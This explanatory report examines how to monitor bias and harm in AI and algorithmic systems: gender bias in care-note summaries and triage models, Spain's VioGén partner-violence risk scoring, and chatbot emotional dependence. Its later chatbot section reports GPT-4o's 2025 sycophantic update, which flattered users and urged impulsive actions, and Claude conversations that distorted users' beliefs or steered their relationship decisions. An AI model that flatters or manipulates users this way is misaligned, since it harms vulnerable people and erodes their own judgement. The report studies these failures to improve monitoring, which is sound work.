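The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Google's teams would examine the findings. It also reported that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, that the third was already out and expected to perform better, and that Google had never recommended the model for medical purposes. Rickman also used small versions of Gemma and Llama 3, because the confidential records had to stay on a secure computer with limited memory. The study tested these models, not the products that councils buy, so it can't show that any council's tool has the same fault as Gemma.

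But newer or larger models are not necessarily fairer. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found differences by race and gender in how open-source models summarised people's life stories. Larger models did not reliably remove these differences, and some may have introduced more bias. Bias also depends on the kind of text being summarised. Rickman cites research in which Llama 3, which had a clean result on care notes, showed more gender bias when summarising material from Wikipedia.

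Tests of newer models also found that gender affected medical decisions. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changed the patient's gender and first name in emergency cases, kept the symptoms, vital signs and medical history the same, and asked models how urgent each case was. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 most clearly tended to underrate the urgency of women's cases. The researchers tested these two models on further versions of the cases to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated gender.

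*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites triage results for five proprietary models, in which swapping gender changed the answer in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. These flip rates show that the models' answers are unstable, but not which gender is worse off. If 20 of 100 cases flip, ten towards more urgency for women and ten towards less, neither gender is worse off on average. Some answers would also change if a tester ran the same version of a case twice, so testers should measure that rate first and subtract it from the flip rate.

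None of these tests used social care records, so they do not show that current models summarise care notes as Gemma did. However, they do make it unsafe to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

### Note-taking tools in use

Many councils and clinics now use tools that listen to a conversation and draft the note. These tools can introduce errors before they summarise anything, when they turn speech into text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations through three commercial products. Of the 565 notes produced, 31.3% contained at least one error that two AI models confirmed in a strict review. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

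There is less evidence from real care. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype tested on 40 recordings of real interactions in Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained something useful, but some material was inaccurate or irrelevant. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in effects by patients' age, background or education, although summaries were worse when patients switched languages during a consultation. Neither study establishes that summaries differ between women and men.

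Councils' evaluations of AI transcription tools in social work have mostly concentrated on efficiency and paid little attention to the people receiving care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch" after a study involving 39 interviews and 17 councils. CARE mentions reports of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

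On 20 November 2026 the British government published its first guidance on AI covering both children's and adults' social care in England. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), cites a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63%, but gives no figures on the accuracy of the notes or on differences between women and men. According to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the guidance is non-statutory, so it does not itself create a legal duty to test for such differences. Rickman had recommended that regulators make bias measurement mandatory.

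### Turning a single study into monitoring

Rickman's study covers four models at one point in time. Gemma and Llama 3 were released in the same year and are similar in size, yet only Gemma's summaries differed by gender. If a supplier replaced Llama 3 with Gemma, a council's tool could begin to understate women's needs. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) treats risk assessment as an ongoing process.

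A council can keep a fixed set of swapped notes and rerun the test whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the note template. These changes are hard to detect. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three products they tested. A council should require notice of changes in its contract, and rerun the test on a schedule in case the supplier fails to give it. If the tool works from audio, the council also needs recordings of the same script in women's and men's voices, because swapping words in a transcript cannot reveal speech recognition errors.

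Reviewers must also count errors the same way in each test. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict review instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A council that changed its review instruction between two tests could mistake the resulting change in the error count for a change in the tool.

Sampling real notes covers what the swap test leaves out, including long records, domestic violence and sex-specific illness. But women and men in care have different needs, so a reviewer can't just count health words as Rickman did. The reviewer has to compare each note with its recording or source documents, list the important facts, and calculate the share the tool lost for each sex.

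If the tool omits an important health fact from 20% of women's notes and 15% of men's, a council would need to review about 900 notes for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. A small council could pool its results with others that use the same product, or combine its monthly samples on a control chart like those hospitals can use to detect drift.

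If the council also keeps both the tool's first draft and the version the social worker signed, reviewers can see how often workers restore a missing fact, and whether they do so as often for women as for men. This would measure part of what Rickman had to infer.

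## Spain's system for scoring the risk of partner violence

Since July 2007, Spanish police have used VioGén, a national system run by the Interior Ministry, to estimate how likely a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner is to be attacked again. By January 2025 they had used it for more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million risk assessments, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current police protocol. To check an estimate, police have to wait to see what happens to the woman, and their own response affects the outcome.

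Spanish law defines gender violence as violence by men against women who are or were their partners, so every victim with a VioGén score is a woman. A monitor therefore needs to compare groups of women with each other, and to check what later happened to the women VioGén scored low. It can't look for a gap between the sexes, as a hospital can.

### From questionnaire to protection

When a woman reports an assault, a police officer fills in a form about her, the man and the violence. The version introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer is supposed to check her account against witnesses and documents. The system, VioGén, gives each indicator a fixed weight, adds up the weights of those present and assigns a risk level based on the total. It does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs change only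 when officials revise them.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that the designers of an earlier version of the form set the lowest cut-off so that few women in danger would fall below it. They also chose the cut-offs to match the number of women at each level to the resources available for protecting them. A low score therefore partly reflects how many women the police can protect. With more officers, the same answers might have put a woman on a higher level.

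Each level carries compulsory protection measures. At the lower levels these are mainly follow-up calls. Women at higher levels get police patrols, and officers track the man's movements. At the extreme level the police provide 24-hour surveillance. Officers later reassess the risk with a second form. Under the 2019 rules they did so within 72 hours at the extreme level, within seven days at the high level, every 30 days at medium and every 60 days at low. A fifth level, below low, was officially called "unappreciated", usually translated as negligible. In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were at the two lowest levels and less than 1% were at the two highest.

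Officers may raise a score they think is too low, but they may not lower one. They keep about 95% of scores. Eticas takes that figure from a 2014 study, and Spanish officials gave the same one in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation. Eticas concludes that officers are handing the decision to the system. That may be right, but the figure alone can't establish it, because some officers will have agreed with the score on the evidence and others will have thought it too high but had no power to change it. It would be more useful to know whether the women whose scores officers raised were in more danger than those whose scores they kept.

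Other signs suggest that police relied on the score more as they used it. They were sceptical of VioGén at first, according to The Star, but later treated it as routine. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which officers relied on the score more as the pandemic added to their workload. No test of the questionnaire before 2007 could have measured this growing reliance, because it depends on how busy officers are and how long they have used the tool.

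Judges can use the scores too. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

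### Killings after a low score

Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and mid-2024, and 247 of those women had VioGén scores. The ministry declined to disclose the scores, so The New York Times used a judicial agency's reports, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. Those reports gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

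The ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. The point about different partners is fair, since VioGén scores the risk from one particular man. The timing is a weaker objection because police are supposed to keep reassessing active cases. A killing more than a year later may mean that they reassessed the woman's risk wrongly or closed her case too soon.

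Between 2015 and 2021, roughly 90% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If the scores were unrelated to the danger of being killed, about 90% of the women killed should have come from those levels, but only 56% did. The other 10% of cases accounted for 44% of the deaths, or about seven times as many deaths per case. This calculation is rough because a count of active cases at year's end differs from a count of scores at the time of assessment. But it suggests that VioGén separates women by risk, and that most deaths still occur among women with low scores because there are so many of them.

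### Checks from outside and inside

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit several times from 2018. The offer was "well received" but led to nothing, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports women who have survived partner violence. Without access to VioGén's code or data, the auditors used public records of killings, interviews with 31 women VioGén had scored, and a survey of seven lawyers.

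More than 80% of the women described problems with the police questionnaire. Many had answered it soon after an assault, while still in shock, and one had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. Others found some questions ambiguous. About a third never learned their score, and one thought the score was the distance in metres that a restraining order would require. If officers record wrong answers, improving the weights will not correct the score.

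The women came from a network of survivors in four regions, so they may have had worse experiences than most, and the sample could not include women who were killed after the system failed to protect them. The records of killings did not contain VioGén scores, so Eticas counted a miss whenever a man killed a woman who had reported violence but had no police protection. This measure reflects everything the police and courts did after her report, so it can't show whether the score was wrong.

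The official validation had the data that Eticas lacked. For VPR4.0, a version of the form, researchers followed 3,907 women from their reports of violence in the autumn of 2015 until late April 2016. They used 60% of the cases to build the model and the other 40% to test it, which is a sound basic design because the test cases played no part in setting the model's weights. However, a follow-up of five to seven months misses later violence, including killings of the kind the ministry mentioned in its own defence. The sample was also far too small to test predictions of homicide. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the women in VioGén have been killed, so a group of 3,907 would include about one. Eticas adds that the people who helped develop VioGén have carried out most of the studies of it.

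A team at two universities in Valencia carried out a more independent assessment, finishing most of its work in late 2022. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reports that VioGén predicts well at the lowest risk levels, where the great majority of women suffer no further attack. It predicts less well at the highest levels, because many of those women are not attacked again either. The team also found signs that women born outside Spain received less protection, or less effective protection, against both repeat violence and homicide. It warned that the data behind this finding were very incomplete, and considered it a serious problem that outsiders could not investigate the question properly. It recommended that the ministry publish anonymised case data, as Catalonia does for the tool that scores its prisoners' risk of reoffending.

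### How protection distorts the results

Even if the ministry published every score and outcome, a monitor could still be unsure how good VioGén is. Overall accuracy is even less useful for predicting homicide than for predicting pneumonia after surgery, because a tool that rated every woman as low risk would be right about 99.97% of the time. The usual alternative is to count repeat attacks, which are much more common. According to the ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated as negligible risk and 14% of those rated as low risk have reported being harmed again.

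But police protection, like treatment for sepsis, can prevent the event that the score predicted. This effect is harder to correct for than in the sepsis case, because the level of protection depends directly on the score.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, the tool rates 100 as high risk and 900 as low risk. Without police protection, men would attack 60 of the high-risk women and 90 of the low-risk women again. Police protect the high-risk women, which prevents two-thirds of the attacks on them.

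| | High score (100 women) | Low score (900 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked again with no protection | 60 | 90 |
| Attacked again with protection for high scores | 20 | 90 |

A monitor sees only the second row, where 80 of the 100 high scores look like false alarms, although 40 of those women escaped an attack only because police protected them. The tool also seems to have flagged only 20 of the 110 women who were attacked (18%). Without protection, it would have flagged 60 of 150 (40%). If protection had prevented 50 of the 60 attacks, both groups would have had the same attack rate, 10%, and the tool would have appeared to have no predictive value.

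Officials who revised the weights using these results could conclude that the warning signs in the high-risk group mattered little, give them less weight, and so remove protection from the women it had kept safe. VioGén does not learn automatically, but its developers do revise it using past cases. Police were also already assigning protection by risk level when the women in the 2015 validation sample reported to them.

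A partial solution is to compare women just on either side of a cut-off. On the VPR4.0 form, medium risk began above 21.886 points. A woman with 21.5 points and a woman with 22.3 were in almost the same danger, but police gave the second more protection. If women just above the line suffered fewer attacks than women just below it, the difference estimates the effect of the extra protection. The monitor can then use that estimate to work out roughly how many attacks there would have been without protection. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, and it requires each woman's exact total and a record of the protection she received. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the ministry has seldom given academics access to VioGén's data.

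The data also leave out women who never go to the police. In an official survey from 2019, only 21.7% of women who had suffered partner violence said they had reported it. Eticas counted 475 women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the parts of Spain that use VioGén, and only 126 of them had previously reported the man who killed them. No change to the scoring could have helped the other 349. Underreporting also affects the repeat-attack figures. A woman who got a low score and little help may decide not to report the next attack, and her low score would then look correct in VioGén's records.

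### What the ministry has changed

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-Scale, which estimates the risk of homicide separately from the risk of another assault. It has 13 indicators, including suicide threats, extreme jealousy and money problems, according to *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide*. When the result suggests a case could be fatal, VioGén marks it as one of "special relevance" and adds a notice to the police file recommending that the court order a further assessment.

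Eticas gives the scale's specificity as 0.60, meaning that it does not flag 60% of the women who are not killed. The audit prints the sensitivity as .084, which must be a misprint, probably for .84, since a scale that flagged 8% of fatal cases and 40% of the rest would be worse than guessing. Even at .84, nearly all the women it flags would survive, because homicide is so rare. So many false alarms are tolerable if a flag leads a forensic team to look more closely at the case. But Bolaños (2026) reported in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that in October 2026 such teams were overloaded in some places and did not yet exist in others.

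The ministry also reviews deaths. After each killing or attempted killing, a specialist police unit must add a report to VioGén. A Fatal Cases Evaluation Board meets regularly to improve procedures (Ministerio del Interior, *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*). Case review can uncover failures that risk scores don't capture. Lobna Hemid, for example, received a low score outside Madrid in January 2022, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had noticed signs of trouble, but they told the New York Times that police never interviewed them. Hemid also had a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. Better answers on the form might have raised her score, but a higher score would have helped only if police had enforced the order. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*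 (Elia, 2026) reports that eight women had restraining orders in force when they were killed.

Reviewers need a comparison group of non-fatal cases to choose new risk factors well. If 40 of 60 files on killings mention money problems, the finding means little until someone checks how many of the women who survived also had money problems.

The latest full revision, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The ministry called it a scheduled update, according to Spain in English (2025), although it followed heavy press criticism. The new protocol abolished the negligible level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. According to the protocol, the old label did not fit later events, because some women rated negligible suffered further attacks, a few of them serious. The protocol also divides low-risk cases by whether the woman has court-ordered protection, and asks police for more detailed information.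 For women rated medium or above, officers must reassess the risk within 15 days of the first assessment. The change of label describes the risk more honestly, but doesn't by itself give women more protection. Comparing figures from before and after the change requires combining the old negligible and low levels.

Few results are available so far. In November 2026 VioGén had 106,992 active cases, with 1,046 (about 1%) at high or extreme risk, close to the share in 2021 (Europa Press, *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). In March 2026 the regional government of Madrid asked for a review of the scoring because three of the last four women killed in the region had low scores (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Those deaths deserve investigation, but four cases are too few to judge a scoring system, particularly one that has always rated most women as low risk.

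National totals can't show whether the new version of VioGén saves lives either. Partners and former partners had killed at least 50 women in 2026 by 1 December, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). The average between 2007 and mid-2024 was about 57 a year, and a yearly total of that size typically varies by seven or eight through chance alone. Only about 14 of the women killed each year had VioGén scores, so if the new version saved two or three of them, the drop in the national total would be too small to distinguish from chance.

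RTVE reports that the acting interior minister has announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. The ministry drew up new risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, and the next government will have to introduce them, according to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*. Including attempted murders gives the analysts more cases to learn from. In November 2026, Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to release its records of technical faults in both versions, as Sánchez (2026) reported in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*.

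European law's requirements are less clear. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) classes VioGén as probably high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but Martínez Garay's team doubted that VioGén counts as AI under the Act, because it does not learn.

### Is VioGén better than police judgement?

The ministry mainly argues that women would be worse off without VioGén. Before 2007, how seriously police took a case depended on the experience of whoever was on duty. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who works with the programme, argues that the form helps a young officer on a night shift recognise danger. Police cannot guard everyone, so they have to set priorities. The ministry also points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007.

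Standard questions probably help inexperienced officers, but the fall in repeat attacks is weak evidence that the scoring reduces them. Spain had passed a broad law against gender violence in 2004, and courts, shelters and public attitudes may have changed over the same years. If more women began reporting less severe violence, the average risk of a repeat attack would also have fallen. Martínez Garay's team found the ministry's claim consistent with the available data, but noted that it is hard to know what would have happened without the system.

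Catalonia and the Basque Country do not use VioGén, but they have too few partner killings for a comparison with the rest of Spain to reveal a modest difference. Eticas's figures imply only 110 there between 2009 and 2019, about ten a year. Both regions also have their own police forces and procedures, so the comparison would not be between VioGén and unaided judgement. A trial that randomly withheld protection from some women would be unethical. According to Eticas, researchers who tried machine learning on VioGén's data ruled out a control group for legal, ethical and social reasons.

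Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, proposes that people record their own decision before they see the machine's. A better test would build on this idea. Officers could enter their own risk level before seeing VioGén's, and the woman would receive the protection attached to the higher of the two. Nobody would get less protection than under the present rules, which already allow officers to raise a score.

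The useful comparison would be between women whom only the officer rated high and women whom only VioGén rated high. Both groups would receive the same protection, so protection would no longer distort the results. If a larger share of the women whom only VioGén rated high were attacked again, VioGén would be better than officers at spotting danger that the other misses. To have an 80% chance of telling a repeat-attack rate of 20% from one of 12%, researchers would need about 330 women in each group, which is feasible in a system with more than 100,000 active cases. They would also have to interview the women afterwards, since not all would report a new attack to the police.

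Even this would not recreate the choice Spain faced in 2007. Officers who have filled in the form for years know its questions well, so their judgement is probably better now than before VioGén.

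## Chatbots, emotional dependence and what usage logs can show

Spanish police learn of some later attacks when women report them. A chatbot's provider usually sees only the conversation, not what the user does next. But it has records of how millions of people use its product, which can reveal some harms but not others.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

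Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said that decision was wrong.

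The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied on the same kind of evidence, including ratings and preferences, so it was badly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

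Users of the new version noticed the problem quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

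OpenAI could have foreseen this harm, and partly did. Its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its release tests covered neither. The company had paid less attention to a change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people were asking for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery can do far more damage when someone describes a plan to stop taking medication than when they share a poem.

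OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would test for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Being able to block a release on qualitative evidence addresses the April failure most directly, because the testers' unease was OpenAI's only warning. OpenAI's account gives no figures on how many people received harmful replies or on whether women and men were affected differently.

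### A four-week trial

OpenAI could reverse the April update within days because everyone received it at once and many people complained. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops more slowly, in one person at a time, and a dependent user may see nothing to complain about. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported two studies of such dependence, a randomised trial and an analysis of ChatGPT's logs.

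Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as trying to cut down and failing.

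On average, participants became slightly less lonely, by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 1 to 4. Their contact with other people also fell, by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 0 to 5. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no control group that went without a chatbot. Holidays or the season could have produced both. In an earlier one-week study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell among people who talked to a chatbot, but it also fell in the control group.

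Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, less social and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The link with dependence was the strongest, at about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for each standard deviation of extra daily use. But participants chose how long to chat, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore used ChatGPT more.

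The comparison between voice and text is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. At average levels of use, people given either voice were less dependent than people who typed, contrary to the common assumption that a more human-like chatbot creates more attachment. But the differences were at most about 0.1 points, and none was statistically significant in a second analysis that followed participants week by week.

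### Differences between women and men

Fang and colleagues found no difference between women and men in emotional dependence in the trial, with an estimate of almost exactly zero and a margin of error of about 0.08 points. They did report that women had less contact with other people than men did at the end of the trial, after adjusting for contact at the start.

That gap was 0.13 points on the scale from 0 to 5. The score averages six questions, such as how many friends the person had seen or heard from since the previous week, so the gap is less than one step on one question, for example answering "two" instead of "three or four". The estimate was 0.13 in a model that included dozens of personal traits and opinions, but 0.08 in the main model and 0.04 in the week-by-week model, where it was not statistically significant. The week-by-week figure averages over the whole period, so it would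 understate a gap that opened only towards the end.

With about 490 people of each gender, the trial could reliably detect a gap of about 0.09 points. It would have needed roughly 2,450 women and 2,450 men to detect a gap of 0.04. Even if a gap were well established, ChatGPT might not have caused it, since women's contact with other people might have fallen more than men's that month anyway.

People who heard a voice of the opposite gender finished the trial 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent, a result that deserves a follow-up study. The researchers assigned the voices at random, so a prior preference for a male or female voice can't explain it. But they had not planned this comparison, and they tested more than 40 predictors against four outcomes. The paper's text describes the effect for any mismatch, while the label in its table mentions only women who heard the male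 voice. A provider that used this result to choose default voices would need to know which description is correct.

All 981 participants identified as women or men, so the trial provides no evidence about non-binary people. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but fewer than four in ten finished (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). If people who found the daily chats upsetting were more likely to leave, the results would understate the harm.

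### Heavy users in ChatGPT's logs

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The team focused on people who used voice mode heavily, and followed about 6,000 of them for up to three months.

Even among these heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users had emotional conversations as often as before or less often, while a small group had them more often.

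An average over all users would almost completely hide that group, just as a hospital's overall figures can hide a decline among women. A provider would have to track the heaviest users separately, or count how many people cross a set level, to notice the change.

Researchers could not use the logs, which included heavy users, to compare women and men, because ChatGPT did not collect users' gender. The trial recorded participants' gender but included few heavy users. A study of gender differences in dependence would need volunteers who state their gender, answer questionnaires over many months and let researchers link the answers to their chats.

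### How Clio analyses private conversations

Providers can also search logs for problems they have not thought of. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a system for this in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts a few features, such as the topic, the language and the task, leaving out private details.
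2. The system turns the descriptions into numbers that capture their meaning, and groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without private details, and the system arranges the clusters from broad subjects to narrow ones.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.

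Analysts see only the remaining summaries. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no clusters containing private data. This is good evidence that Clio protects privacy in normal operation, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from this kind of summary. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to repeat it often.

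Clio can find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of their individual conversations broke the company's rules. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

In ordinary use, the minimum cluster size protects people in small groups but also hides harm to them. Suppose the system drops any cluster with fewer than 50 accounts, and 80 people have conversations showing the same harmful pattern. The system keeps that cluster, but if analysts split it into 45 women and 35 men, the system drops both groups. Analysts could compare larger clusters, study a longer period or, for a serious harm, run a restricted investigation without the minimum.

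Analysts also can't use Clio to compare women and men without knowing users' gender. Clio could extract gender from conversations in which people mention it, but those conversations are not typical. Someone asking about pregnancy or a husband is more likely to reveal her gender than someone fixing a spreadsheet, so the comparison would confuse differences between women and men with differences in what they were discussing.

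### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Anthropic used Clio to study chats that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions and actions. One model screened out irrelevant chats, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

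Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three severe risks, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In such chats, Claude might agree that the user's family and the government were conspiring against them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such chats.

The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Some told Claude "it wasn't me". The margins of error are small (0.045% to 0.052% for false beliefs), but they account only for sampling error, not for the model's mistakes in rating conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

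About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave them, and wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them.

A chatbot could produce a gendered harm even if it treated everyone alike, because women and men may discuss different topics and some topics are riskier than others. Suppose that 20% of women's conversations and 10% of men's are about relationships, and that 8% of relationship conversations carry a risk, compared with 1% of all others. The overall rate would then be 2.4% for women and 1.7% for men. A monitor should therefore compare women and men within each topic as well as overall. A gap within a topic might mean that the model answers women and men differently.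 If the gap appears only in the overall rate, the remedy would be to make the chatbot handle the riskier topic more safely for everyone.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for change over time, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited period. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took place over months, so it could also reflect a change in users. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of it, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The data don't follow individuals, so they cannot show whether anyone became more dependent.

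Users gave these potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure and means that a provider cannot use user satisfaction to measure safety. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or accepted moral judgements that were not their own, probably because users in such chats often expressed regret.

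### What happens outside the chat

Chat logs rarely show whether the chatbot was right. Suppose a woman describes her partner's behaviour and Claude calls him abusive. If he is not, Claude may have helped to end a good relationship, but if he is, a more cautious reply might have left her in danger. Sharma and colleagues reasonably treat confident verdicts on a partner's character as a risk to the user's own judgement, but some people in their data were also disclosing domestic violence. A provider that trained its model to avoid all such verdicts would improve its score on this measure but might fail abused women.

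The study also examined each conversation separately. A user who regrets a message may never mention it to Claude, or may do so in a new chat a week later. Users may also switch to a different chatbot, stop using chatbots, or recover with the help of friends. Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining log analysis with user surveys and studies of real-world effects. For advice about partners, researchers could ask volunteers some months later whether they felt safer and whether they still agreed with what they had done.

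### Estimating how many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. The other two figures each come to about 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

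The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, since many people have such symptoms without using a chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or find out whether symptoms began or worsened after heavy use.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Consider an invented detector that finds 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). If 0.07% of users have the signs, the results for a million users would be:

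| | Has the signs | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, about 39%, are true cases. The detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 people without signs, but people without signs outnumber true cases by more than 1,400 to one.

The detector also flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate. Analysts can correct for this if they know its accuracy:

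true rate = (share flagged + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

Here that gives (0.00163 + 0.999 - 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 - 1), or 0.07%. But a small error in the specificity changes the answer a lot. If the specificity were really 99.95%, the same flags would imply a true rate of about 0.13%. Experts would need to check the detector on roughly 20,000 users without the signs to tell those two specificities apart reliably.

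A small difference in the detector's specificity between women and men could also look like a difference in mental health. Suppose that 0.07% of each group have the signs, but the detector clears 99.9% of the men without them and only 99.8% of the women, perhaps because it misclassifies a way of describing feelings that is more common among women. It would flag 0.16% of men and 0.26% of women. A monitor might conclude that women were 1.6 times as likely to be in crisis, even though the true rates were equal. Before comparing the two groups, the provider would have to measure the detector's error rates for each.

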